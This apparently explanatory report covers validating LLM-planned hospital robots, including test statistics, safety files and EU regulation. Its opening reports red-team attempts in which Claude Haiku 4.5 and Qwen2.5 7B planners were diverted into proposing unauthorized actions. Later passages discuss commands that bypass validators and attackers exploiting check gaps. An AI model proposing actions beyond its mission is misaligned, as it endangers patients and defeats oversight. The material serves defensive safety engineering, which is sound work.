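Chepuri and Srivastava made 240 attempts to divert two planners from their missions. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorized action in 23 of 120 attempts, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. The validator, AuthGuard-R, rejected all 109 actions. It kept working even though Qwen failed almost four times as often as Claude, and a validator needs this kind of independence from the model it checks.

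The evidence is narrow, and the researchers call their results preliminary. They tested actions as structured data, without a simulator or a running robot. A separate test covered only seven legitimate actions. All seven passed, but that is too few to estimate how often the check would obstruct staff.

In an early run, AuthGuard-R also let through an action it should have stopped. The mission was supposed to allow a return to base only when the battery was low, but the written policy omitted that condition. A signature could not reveal the omission, because it proves who approved a mission, not that the mission is complete or sensible. After the researchers added the condition, AuthGuard-R rejected the same action.

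The check doesn't protect against a false position either. Chepuri and Srivastava note that if the robot's software reports room 101 while the robot is in room 103, a check that works correctly may approve an action in the wrong room. The hospital could scan a fixed marker at the door before the robot releases the medicine.

### Commands that never reach the check

Even a fully independent validator can't stop a command it doesn't receive. In the illustrative example, if 5% of the model's wrong commands bypass the validator and reach the wheels, and the validator misses 2% of the rest, 69 wrong commands per 100,000 get through. The result would be the same if 5% of the model's errors had a cause that also made the validator miss them.

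*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measured coverage for software agents. The study ran the same 15 test actions under eight arrangements, one of which had no checks, and compared each check's log with a separate record from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Under every arrangement, some actions took effect without any check evaluating them. An arrangement that combined two checks evaluated only seven of the 15 actions, because the second check added information about actions the first already covered but didn't cover any new ones.

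The study didn't involve robots, and 15 actions can't show what share of an agent's ordinary work goes unchecked. An action also counted as "checked" if it went through a check, even if the check made the wrong decision. The comparison of logs is the most useful part of the study for a hospital, because a validator can't record a command that bypasses it, so its own log can look complete when it isn't. The hospital could compare the validator's log with the motor drive's record of movements and investigate every movement without a matching approval.

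Toyoda and colleagues also found that checks placed where they cover more actions can have less information about what each action is for. In the hospital, a check inside the motor drive would receive every speed command but couldn't detect whether the robot was taking tablets to the waste room. A check beside the planner could compare the destination with the order but might miss commands from other software. The hospital therefore has a good reason to limit speed at the drive and check destinations beside the planner.

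### Can a single layer be enough?

Some dangers don't exist yet when the validator makes its decision. The May 2026 position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues more generally that no single layer of checks can certify a language-model agent as safe, because the necessary information arrives in stages.

| Question | Information needed | When it is available |
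|---|---|---|
| Does the plan follow the request and the rules? | The request, the user's role and the policies | Before the robot observes its surroundings |
| Do present conditions allow it? | Sensor readings and the approved operating conditions | After observation, before movement |
| Is the movement itself safe? | The robot's changing position, speed and commands | During movement |

Two errands can have the same request and the same plan to enter room 15, but in one the room is free and in the other a clinical procedure is under way. A check that receives only the request and the plan can't tell them apart. This part of the argument is sound, and it applies equally to fixed code and to a very capable model.

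This shows that checking has to continue as information arrives, but it doesn't show that the hospital needs three separate products. The paper concedes that a single component could meet the paper's requirements by recreating the three stages internally.

SafeGate is a useful test of the argument because it checks the plan first and then monitors the task. In Obi and colleagues' design, it compares its safety conditions with the current scene before and after each action. This catches many changes that a single check would miss, but not changes that occur and need a response during an action. A 10-metre drive at 0.8 m/s takes 12.5 seconds, so the hospital would still need its laser scanner during the drive.

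Engineers can sometimes make later information unnecessary. A robot too light and slow to injure anyone on contact doesn't need to detect people to prevent collision injuries. "Structurally required" is therefore too strong a claim to make about every machine and hazard. The argument is much more convincing for a 100 kg robot among frail patients.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) also concludes that its calculated safety bounds would remain valid, but might be too cautious, if several layers relied on the same language model and failed together. This is consistent with the earlier calculations, which define failure differently. The paper explains that correlated errors can help when any single error counts as a failure, but they hurt when a backup is supposed to catch the first error.

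Suppose each of three layers fails on 1% of errands. If each guards against a different danger, any one failure makes the errand unsafe, so 3% of errands are unsafe if the failures never coincide, but only 1% if they always do. Now suppose one layer is a backup for another, so harm occurs only if both fail. Both fail on 0.01% of errands if their failures are independent, but on 1% if they always fail together, which is a hundred times as many.

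A validator that catches the planner's mistakes is a backup. The hospital couldn't use the paper's bounds to show that the validator will still work when the planner fails, though they could help it combine protections against different dangers.

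## How much risk reduction can test results support?

Even a validator that shares nothing with the planner will miss some unsafe commands. If the hospital's tests show that it misses 2%, the hospital may want to claim in its risk assessment that the validator makes unsafe commands 50 times rarer. Some reliability experts would allow this claim under strict conditions, while others think a measured failure rate for software means very little.

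### Targets per demand and per hour

A demand is an occasion when a safety function has to act, so every unsafe command is a demand on a validator. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text, explains that engineers use the probability of failure per demand if demands come less than once a year on average, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour if demands come more often or the function works continuously.

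ISO 13849, a machinery standard, has five performance levels, from a to e. It covers only functions with more than one demand a year, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), so it uses the hourly measure throughout. The table combines Lundteigen's figures for IEC 61508 with the ISO 13849 bands in Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*.

| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | Failures per demand at the same SIL | ISO 13849 |
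|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | None | a |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | b and c, divided at 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None |

The limit for SIL 1 is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. That is one in 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years of continuous operation.

A validator may receive hundreds of unsafe commands a year, so it belongs under the hourly measure, which Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* equates with the hazard rate. A miss rate of 2% looks like SIL 1 in the per-demand column, but the hazard rate is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure. That miss rate would allow one hazardous event in 50 years only if the function had one demand a year.

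Lundteigen explains that earning a SIL means meeting requirements for hardware, software development and procedures as well as the numerical target. She adds that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, doesn't permit AI. Chambers (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, quotes an email from the safety researcher Peter Ladkin, who writes that nobody he knows who is working on the next edition sees a way for deep neural networks to meet its software requirements. For a learned judge, the SIL bands are therefore useful only for comparison.

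### One unsafe command every 500 hours

Suppose each of the hospital robot's 200 daily errands takes six commands, so the model sends 50 an hour. If 0.2% of them are unsafe and the validator misses 2% of those, the rate of unsafe commands that get through is

50 × 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.002 per hour

That is one in 500 hours, or about one every three weeks. This rate is 200 times the SIL 1 limit and 20 times the limit for performance level a. To meet the SIL 1 limit by itself, the validator could miss at most one unsafe command in 10,000.

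Most unsafe commands that get through will not injure anyone. Suppose they are all too fast, a separate speed monitor fails to act on 1% of them, and a patient is close enough to be hurt on 10% of the remaining occasions. The rate of dangerous encounters is then

0.002 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000002 per hour

or one in about 57 years. This is within the SIL 1 band, but the monitor contributes more of the reduction than the validator does. The multiplication is also valid only if no shared cause defeats them both.

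The hospital must also avoid counting exposure twice. IFA, the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, explains that the performance level a machine needs already depends on how often people are exposed and whether they can avoid the harm (IFA, 2017). If the hospital chose a lower level because patients are rarely in the robot's way, it can't also multiply the failure rate by 0.1 for the same reason.

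### What a clean test record supports

The 2% miss rate in this example is an assumption. In practice, the hospital would have to estimate the rate from tests, and a validator that passes every test may still have a substantial miss rate.

Suppose the validator misses a share p of unsafe commands. The chance that it catches all of n independent test commands is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual method finds the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

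(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher miss rate would make a test record with no misses even less likely, so engineers say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than this value.

| Unsafe test commands, all caught | Miss rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | At most about 5.8% |
| 299 | Below 1% |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% |
| 29,956 | Below 0.01% |

Fifty clean tests are therefore too few to support the 2% in the example. By the same formula, the 43 proposals that Schall's process-plant checks caught support the claim that the miss rate is at most 6.7%, and SafeGate's 100 blocked commands support a limit of 3%.

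If the validator misses even one of 299 commands, the tests support only the claim that its miss rate is at most about 1.6%. The hospital could plan from the start to allow one miss, but it would then need 473 tests to support a limit of 1%. It also cannot repair the fault and keep the other 298 results. Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that the count must restart after a failure, because software that needed repairs probably contains more faults.

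The hourly targets require very long records of failure-free operation. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate that supporting a failure rate below 0.00001 per hour with 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without failure. One robot would have to run continuously for about 34 years. An annex to IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reprint, lists three million hours for SIL 1 because it uses the lowest failure rate in that band.

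The hospital also can't wait for the robot to produce 30,000 unsafe commands in service, which would take the same 34 years at one every ten hours. Engineers therefore have to write or provoke unsafe commands in a simulator, and the test result depends on how closely those commands resemble the ones the model will issue in service.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and represent real use, and that the system stays the same. Ladkin and Littlewood add that somebody must detect every failure. In a hospital, a missed command that hurts nobody could easily go unrecorded.

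#### Independent tests

If the hospital makes 299 tests by wording each of 13 commands in 23 ways, a check that compares numbers may receive only 13 different inputs. Thirteen tests without a miss support the claim that the miss rate is at most 21%.

Software with a memory causes a subtler problem, since its output may depend on earlier events. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The formula would then support a failure rate below 0.00009 per hour, even though the program would fail the next day.

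A validator that tracks the contents of each box also has memory. Ladkin and Littlewood show that engineers can still use the statistics if the software regularly returns to a known starting state and they treat everything between two resets as one test. But if the hospital resets its validator every night, it gets only one test a day, and 299 tests take almost ten months.

#### Representative tests

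Ladkin and Littlewood require the mix of inputs in the tests to be identical to the mix in use, and they show with an example why "similar" is not enough. Some programs enter a maintenance mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs. The developer's records contain no such inputs, because nobody counts maintenance as normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the program stops doing its job, even though every other input matches the records. They also describe software that its developer believed did not depend on GPS, but that soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

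A validator's miss rate can vary widely with the mix of test cases. RoboGuard's was under 2.5% in one study and 39% in another.

#### An unchanged system

Daniels and Tudor note that a reliability claim holds only for the tested version on the tested hardware. Any update to a learned judge therefore restarts the count of tests that support the claim. Less obviously, a fixed validator's miss rate can change when the hospital updates only the planner.

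Suppose the validator catches every command that is too fast and misses every command that is dangerous because of its context. Of 1,000 unsafe commands, 980 are too fast and 20 are dangerous because of context, so the miss rate is 2%. A new planner then makes 90% fewer speeding errors and the same number of contextual ones. With 98 speeding commands and 20 contextual ones, the miss rate rises to 17%, even though the validator hasn't changed and still misses 20 commands. The miss rate depends on both the validator and the planner, so engineers have to measure it again after changing either.

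Planners also don't stay in service long enough to build a record. DeepMind scheduled one of its planners to shut down less than five months after its release. In five months, the hospital robot would issue about 365 unsafe commands, and if the validator caught them all, that result would support a miss rate of about 0.8%. A fleet of 100 robots could support 0.01% in the same time if they all worked under the same conditions. Daniels and Tudor doubt that hours from many copies equal one long run, because a fault that takes days to develop won't appear in a million one-hour runs.

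#### Deliberate attack

The formula applies to commands drawn at random from ordinary use. An attacker who finds a gap in a fixed check can send the same command repeatedly, so the miss rate for that attacker is 100%. Ladkin and Littlewood make a similar point about the maintenance mode, which a malicious insider could use to keep the software out of action almost continually. More random tests don't stop an attacker from finding and exploiting a gap, because the attacker can keep searching after the tests have ended.

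### Is a measured rate worth anything?

Daniels and Tudor conclude that statistical models of software failure generally make unwarranted assumptions and give overly optimistic results. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, supports this view by warning against using software levels as if they were hardware failure rates. The annex to IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence, though only as guidance.

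*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that the method has succeeded in assessing protection software for nuclear power plants in the UK. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that some nuclear protection systems are suitable because they start from the same state each time, respond over a short period and then reset, so one demand doesn't affect the next.

A learned judge in a hospital meets few of these conditions. Its inputs vary with the building and the planner, its developer may replace it within months, and people can try to deceive it. Tests can still show that one version is worse than another or that a judge is too unreliable to use, but they can't justify multiplying the robot's accident rate by 0.02. A fixed speed check is much closer to the nuclear case, but engineers have a better way to assess it.

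### Proof and exhaustive testing

If the robot's software stores speed as a 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possible values. A computer that tests a million values a second can run the speed check on all of them in 72 minutes. If the check accepts every value from 0 to 0.8 and rejects all others, the result needs no confidence level, because every possible value has been tested.

Testing every possible input stops being practical as soon as the check uses a second number. If the permitted speed also depends on the distance to the nearest person, there are about 18 billion billion combinations, which the same computer would need more than 500,000 years to test. Engineers can instead prove mathematically that the code accepts only speeds within the limit for the distance. The proof covers each path through the code, for every value that could take that path.

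For fixed checks, a proof of this kind avoids the two largest weaknesses of statistical testing, because it still holds after the hospital changes the planner and an attacker can't find an exception by trying more commands.

In practice, the proof may contain a mistake, or the tool that translates the code for the machine may introduce one. Ladkin and Littlewood mention research that combines test records with evidence that a program has no faults. If q is the probability that the check is free of faults, and p is its miss rate if it isn't, the chance that it handles n demands without a miss is

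q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

If engineers are 99% sure that the check has no faults, the chance that it catches all of n unsafe commands is at least 99%, however large n is. By comparison, a validator with a miss rate of 0.1% has only a 42% chance of catching all 876 of the robot's unsafe commands in a year. The weakness of this approach is that the 99% is largely a matter of judgement.

Kolhar (2026), a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI, thinks the behaviour of the most autonomous robots is too varied to list in test cases. In *We know how to build smarter robots*, he argues that these robots need formal guarantees about what they must never do, as well as large-scale simulation and tests in which engineers try to make them fail.

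### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that the check follows its specification, but not that the speed limit is low enough or that the distance reading is accurate. The consultancy Exponent (2026) warns that systems can work as intended and still produce bad outcomes, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

The computer that runs the check can also fail. A memory fault could change the limit from 0.8 to 8, even if the program was correct when the hospital installed it. The hourly targets suit this kind of failure much better. IFA explains that engineers calculate the hourly figure from component lifetimes, the self-tests that detect faults and the arrangement of the hardware. They deal with software faults separately, through measures to avoid and control them. The hospital could therefore support a claim for its speed check with a proof of the code and a failure rate for the hardware.

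That claim would cover only speed. Lundteigen points out that a SIL always belongs to a specific safety function, never to a whole system. In the example with 980 speeding commands and 20 contextual ones, the check already catches every speeding command, so proving it correct would not reduce the 0.002 unsafe commands per hour. The hospital would have to deal with the contextual commands separately, for example by scanning each box before the robot takes it to the waste room.

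## How validation is evidenced in a safety file

A proof that the speed check rejects 2.5 m/s helps the hospital only if someone can later find it, see which version of the code it covers and confirm that the robot still runs that version, possibly after the engineer who wrote the proof has left. The hospital therefore keeps the proof in its safety file, along with the reasons for having the check.

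### What a reviewer must be able to trace

A reviewer who opens the safety file two years after delivery should be able to find out why, for example, a robot is limited to 0.8 m/s. She should be able to start from the hazard, a collision with a patient, and trace it to the unsafe command that could cause it, then to the requirement, design, tests, results, remaining risk and records from daily use.

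The requirement, the code and the tests have to match. If the hospital lowers the speed limit in the requirement from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s but nobody updates the code or the tests, a command of 0.9 m/s still gets through and every test still passes, so a reviewer who reads only the test report won't see the problem.

The safety file also needs to let a reader trace each rule in the code back to the hazard it addresses. Otherwise, an engineer who finds a rule inconvenient can't tell whether it is safe to delete.

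The safety case argues from this material that the robot is acceptably safe. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must draw up separate technical documentation before selling a machine and keep it for at least ten years. This documentation includes a description of the machine, the risk assessment, the protective measures, the remaining risks, drawings and test results. It doesn't have to include an argument connecting them, so a manufacturer can comply without writing a safety case.

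The technical documentation describes the robot as sold, so a separate file has to cover the hospital's ramps and its patients with walking frames. The hospital keeps that file. A hospital that builds a robot for its own use counts as the manufacturer and needs both.

### Claims, arguments and counter-evidence

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They compare the established practice with recent safety cases for advanced AI models and find that the AI cases often leave out important parts of it.

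One of their criticisms concerns a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The hospital could easily make the same mistake by putting the speed check's test report under the claim "The robot does not injure patients by driving too fast." The report shows only how the code treats numbers. The claim needs at least three others beneath it:

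- 0.8 m/s is slow enough for the patients in these corridors;
- no command above 0.8 m/s reaches the controller;
- if the robot goes faster anyway, the speed monitor stops it in time.

The argument explains why these claims are enough, and each claim needs its own evidence. The test report supports only part of the second claim.

Feakins and colleagues also object to safety cases that begin when the product is finished. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. For the hospital, the case should start when somebody chooses the robot's motor, because a slower motor might remove the hazard, and the hospital can only add checks once the robot arrives.

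Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case written to justify a decision already taken. Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should collect evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. This answers only part of the objection, because people who have to argue that a robot is safe still have a motive to look for evidence that it is.

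One proposed remedy is a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That is a reason for caution, but the hospital still needs a place to record unfavourable evidence. It could simply require every entry in the file to state the strongest evidence against its claim and what the hospital did about it.

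*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a structure for the whole safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument covers the whole system, whether its AI does one narrow task or is a general-purpose model, and keeps the established norms of sensitivity to context, traceability and proportionality to risk.

For the hospital, a whole-system argument would cover the brakes, the floor and the staff as well as the validator. Sensitivity to context means that a limit justified for a corridor isn't justified for a ramp until somebody has examined the ramp. Under proportionality, the hospital can write a full entry for the speed check and one line for the lamp on the tray. People will have to judge how much evidence is enough for each hazard, because the structure doesn't specify an amount.

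### The entry for the speed check

The entry below is complete, but both it and the robot are invented. The entry covers only the check on commanded speed. The speed monitor, laser scanner and brakes would each have their own entry.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The loaded robot, 100 kg, hits a patient in a corridor at more than 0.8 m/s |
| Unsafe command | A `move_to` with a speed above 0.8 m/s, below 0 or not a number |
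| Requirement | Only speeds from 0 to 0.8 m/s reach the controller, by any route |
| Design | Fixed code reads the speed once, compares it with the limit and sends the controller its own copy of the number, never the model's text. It keeps two copies of the limit and shuts down if they differ |
| Response to rejection | The robot doesn't start the new movement. The planner receives the reason and may try once more, and then a member of staff decides |
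| Response to failure | A command without a verdict after 10 ms expires. If the check crashes, the safety controller moves the robot clear of doors at up to 0.2 m/s if the scanner shows a free path, and otherwise stops it at once |
| Assumptions | 0.8 m/s is slow enough here; the wheels have the diameter set in the drive software; no ramp is steeper than 3% |
| Boundary tests | Engineers ran all 4,294,967,296 possible 32-bit values. The check accepted 1,061,997,775 and rejected the rest, as they had calculated beforehand |
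| Malformed-input tests | 60 messages, including a missing unit, km/h, a decimal comma, two speeds and text cut off halfway. The check rejected all 60 |
| Fault injection | During test drives, engineers crashed the check, delayed its verdict, cut its connection and changed one copy of the limit to 8, 20 times each. The robot responded as required in all 80 trials |
| Timing | The slowest of one million verdicts took 3.1 ms |
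| False rejections | 3 of 36,000 commands in a 30-day trial, all with a decimal comma. The check also rejected 71 commands that were too fast |
| Proof that no command avoids the check | The drive accepts only messages signed with the check's secret key. Engineers sent unsigned commands through all five ports and the wireless link, and the wheels didn't move. In the trial, every movement in the drive's record had a matching approval |
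| Counter-evidence | In an earlier trial, the drive recorded a movement at 1.1 m/s without an approval. A technician had used a maintenance laptop. Engineers closed that route and restarted the trial |
| Versions | Check 2.3, limit file 4, planner model of 3 August, prompt 14, map 7, drive software 5.1 |
| Remaining risk | 0.8 m/s may be too fast beside a patient with a walking frame; the robot may roll faster than commanded on a ramp |
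| Operating record | One year of verdicts, compared every month with the drive's record |
| Approval | The head of clinical engineering, who owns the check, and a reviewer from outside the project signed on 2 September. Approval ends after 12 months or at the next change to a listed version |

The rows differ a good deal in strength. The boundary test covers every number the check can receive, so it exposes faults that a few sample values could miss. For example, computers store 0.8 in binary, and the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.800000012. If the code compared that 32-bit number with a more precise 64-bit version of 0.8, it would reject the exact speed the hospital permits. Calculating the number of accepted values beforehand makes the result easy to verify.

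Nobody can test every malformed message, because there is no limit to the ways of writing one, so the design matters more than the 60 tests. For example, if a message contains two speeds, 0.5 and 2.5, the check might read the first and the controller might read the second. Sending the controller the number that the check read prevents this mismatch, even for messages that nobody thought to test.

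The 80 fault trials alone would support only the claim that the robot responds wrongly in at most 3.7% of cases, and only if the trials were independent and typical of real faults. Engineers would also need the design documents to show why a crash leads to a safe response.

The proof about routes holds only while the secret key stays secret. If a technician copies the key to a laptop, the laptop can send the drive any speed command with a valid signature. The monthly comparison with the drive's record is meant to detect this, since movements commanded from the laptop would have no matching approvals.

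The assumptions need as much attention as the tests. If maintenance staff fit wheels that are 10% larger, a command of 0.8 m/s moves the robot at 0.88 m/s and its kinetic energy rises by 21%, even though the check still works as coded. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the assumption about wheel size, and the instructions for changing wheels should refer to its entry in the safety file.

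### Existence, function and change

The source code, design drawing and list of versions show that the hospital has a validator, but not that it works or even that the robot is running it. The version number in the file should match the one the robot reports.

The boundary, malformed-input and fault tests, together with the attempts to bypass the check, provide evidence that it works. This evidence shows how the check performed when it was tested, so it loses value when something changes. The hospital needs repeated tests and the operating record to show that the check still works.

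A short daily test would help. Each morning, before the motor has power, a program could send a command of 0.9 m/s and confirm that the check rejects it. After a year, the file would contain 365 dated rejections. The test would reveal within a day if somebody had switched the check off, but it wouldn't cover unusual inputs.

What the hospital has to repeat depends on the change.

| Change | What could go wrong | What the hospital repeats |
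|---|---|---|
| Planner model | The new model writes speeds in another unit or format | Malformed-input tests; a replay of recorded requests to count false rejections |
| Prompt | A new instruction renames the speed field or adds a second one | The same tests as for a new model |
| Map | The robot's area now includes a steeper ramp or a ward with frailer patients | Speed measurements on the ramp; the justification for 0.8 m/s |
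| Rule | Someone enters the new limit in the wrong unit | The boundary and fault tests, with new expected results; approval of the limit |

The boundary test stays valid when the model or prompt changes, but there is no such test for a learned judge that interprets scenes.

The change to the map is the easiest to overlook. The new ward affects the claim that 0.8 m/s is slow enough, but no software test would detect this. An engineer could reasonably conclude that a new map can't affect the speed check, because the check doesn't use the map.

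### Triggers for review

An injury, a near miss or any movement without a matching approval should reopen the entry. The hospital can also set a threshold for the number of rejections that would reopen it. The trial had 74 rejections in 30 days, or about 2.5 a day. If rejections occur independently at that rate, ten or more in one day should happen by chance only about once a decade. Ten in a day would therefore be a good reason to check whether the supplier has changed the model without notice.

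Too few rejections can be worse than too many. At the trial's rate, the chance of a week without one is e^−17.3, or about one in 30 million. If that happens, either the model has stopped proposing fast speeds or the check has stopped rejecting them. The morning test shows which, so the log should keep test commands separate from real ones.

Staff complaints belong in the file too. If nurses have begun pushing the robot by hand because it keeps refusing errands, the log may look excellent even though the check brings little benefit to people in the corridor.

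### Logs and privacy

The speed check needs to record the time, the commanded speed, the limit, the result and the software versions for each verdict. At 1,200 commands a day, that is 438,000 records a year, which would fit on a memory stick. Storing camera images continuously would take far more space and would put pictures of patients in the file.

The speed check does not need the nurse's voice or name. The check on who may give orders needs an identity, but its log can use a code while a different department keeps the list of names. Room numbers can also be sensitive, since regular deliveries to an isolation room can reveal that a patient has an infection. Investigators may need images after a collision, so the robot could hold those from the last 30 seconds in memory and save them only after an emergency stop.

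If nurses expect the log to be used in their appraisals, some may borrow a colleague's badge or stop reporting near misses, which would make the log less useful for safety. Before the robot arrives, the hospital should decide who may read the log and for what purpose.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers most machines sold or put into service in the EU, though not road vehicles or machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories. The speed check meets the EU's definition of a safety function if the risk assessment relies on it.

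The control systems of all such machines must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. SafeGate would therefore need to stop users from adding a template that weakens the protection.

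The machine must identify its safety software and collect evidence of any intervention in it. A log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years after each upload.

#### Autonomous and self-evolving machines

Further duties apply to machines that are designed for varying degrees of autonomy and whose behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving". Their control systems:

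- must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space;
- must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for one year;
- must allow people to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The first of these duties is awkward to apply to an LLM-directed robot, because "whatever a nurse asks" is not a defined task. A list of permitted skills and a map of permitted areas would define one, and an output validator could enforce both. The duty therefore gives manufacturers a strong legal reason to check commands, although the regulation doesn't prescribe a validator. A manufacturer could also enforce the movement space with a safety-rated monitor that compares the robot's position with the permitted area.

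The one-year record covers the verdicts of a validator that performs a safety function. The European Union requires this record and the five-year log "exclusively" to answer an authority's reasoned request for proof that the machine complies. A hospital that wanted to use the same data to measure how fast its nurses work would have to justify that use separately under data-protection law.

As an autonomous mobile machine, the hospital robot must either work inside a protected enclosure or detect people and obstacles that could be at risk. It can't work in an enclosure, so it must detect them. If the robot has a remote supervisor, the supervisor's controls may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, not order a faster delivery.

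The technical documentation must contain the source code or logic of safety-related software if an authority needs it to check compliance. For an autonomous machine whose safety depends on sensor data, the manufacturer must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the developers tested it. If an LLM bought from another company has a safety role, the manufacturer may find this hard because the supplier may not disclose its training data, and that is another reason to give the role to fixed code.

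#### Who needs an outside assessment

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. However, the European Union requires a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, to assess safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". The same applies when such a system is built into a machine, but the notified body then examines only that system, not the whole machine.

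| Part of the hospital robot | Does this rule require a notified body? |
|---|---|
| LLM planner with no safety function | No |
| Fixed speed check | No |
| Learned judge with a safety function that keeps learning in service | Yes |
| Learned judge with a safety function whose parameters no longer change | Open to dispute |

The laser scanner and the safety controller are on a different list. Their manufacturers may assess them without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

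The wording of the regulation supports two readings of the last row in the table. The European Union's recitals, which explain the purpose of a law, exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. An LLM doesn't fit this exclusion well, because its behaviour comes from training and it does far more than execute certain programmed functions. The recitals also give data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as the reasons for outside assessment, and an LLM can have all four whether or not its parameters change. A manufacturer could still argue that a model with fixed parameters can't learn, so it doesn't evolve.

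For a fixed model that classifies images, the first reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving". That reading is much weaker for an agent that stores notes from earlier errands and later acts on them, or for a model that its supplier updates over the internet. A manufacturer who relies on such a judge for safety would be unwise to assume that self-assessment is enough. The same uncertainty affects the duties on task and movement space, because they also apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic, even if the LLM has no safety function.

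#### Updates after sale

A person who updates a machine's software can legally become its manufacturer. This happens when the update is a "substantial modification", meaning that the original manufacturer didn't foresee it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Suppose the hospital replaces the planner with a model that can also use an arm on the robot, and the arm then needs guards that require changes to the safety control system. The hospital would probably have to carry out a new conformity assessment. Changing the prompt so that the robot greets patients politely would clearly not be a substantial modification.

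The European Union expects a manufacturer's risk assessment to cover the updates it foresees. A manufacturer who knows that planners stay in service for only a few months should therefore describe in advance how it will test a replacement, because calling an update "foreseen" does little good without that description.

### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act would also have applied its rules for high-risk AI to some machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap by moving machinery to the part of the Act where only a few articles apply directly. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, expects that in principle manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the Act.

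The requirements will return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. A robot sold in early 2027 will therefore meet the Machinery Regulation as it stands, while one sold two years later will probably have to meet more requirements. The AI Act's own rules for AI in products also take effect on 2 August 2028, so the change doesn't open a gap between the two.

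The European Union also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or user assistance no longer counts, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. An LLM planner could fall into either category. If only the planner keeps the robot below 0.8 m/s, its failure endangers patients, however the manufacturer markets it. If an independent monitor limits the speed, the manufacturer has a better case that the planner is not a safety component, but only as far as speed is concerned, because the planner could still send the wrong medicine.

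Under this part of the AI Act, an AI safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment. Whether machinery needs one depends on what "self-evolving" means.

### UL 4600 and UL 3115

Two American documents, UL 4600 and UL 3115, treat this evidence differently. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists topics that the case must address, but it does not set a pass mark, such as a maximum accident rate. UL 3115 is an outline of investigation for products that use AI. Certifiers use such outlines to assess types of product that do not yet have a consensus standard.

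UL 4600 is therefore more useful for organising the hospital's argument, while an assessment under UL 3115 could supply one piece of evidence about the AI in the robot. A certificate wouldn't show whether the hospital's maintenance laptop can bypass the speed check. Neither document gives a legal presumption that the robot meets the Machinery Regulation, because the European Union grants that presumption mainly to machines that follow its own harmonised standards or common specifications.

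### Evidence from outside the validator

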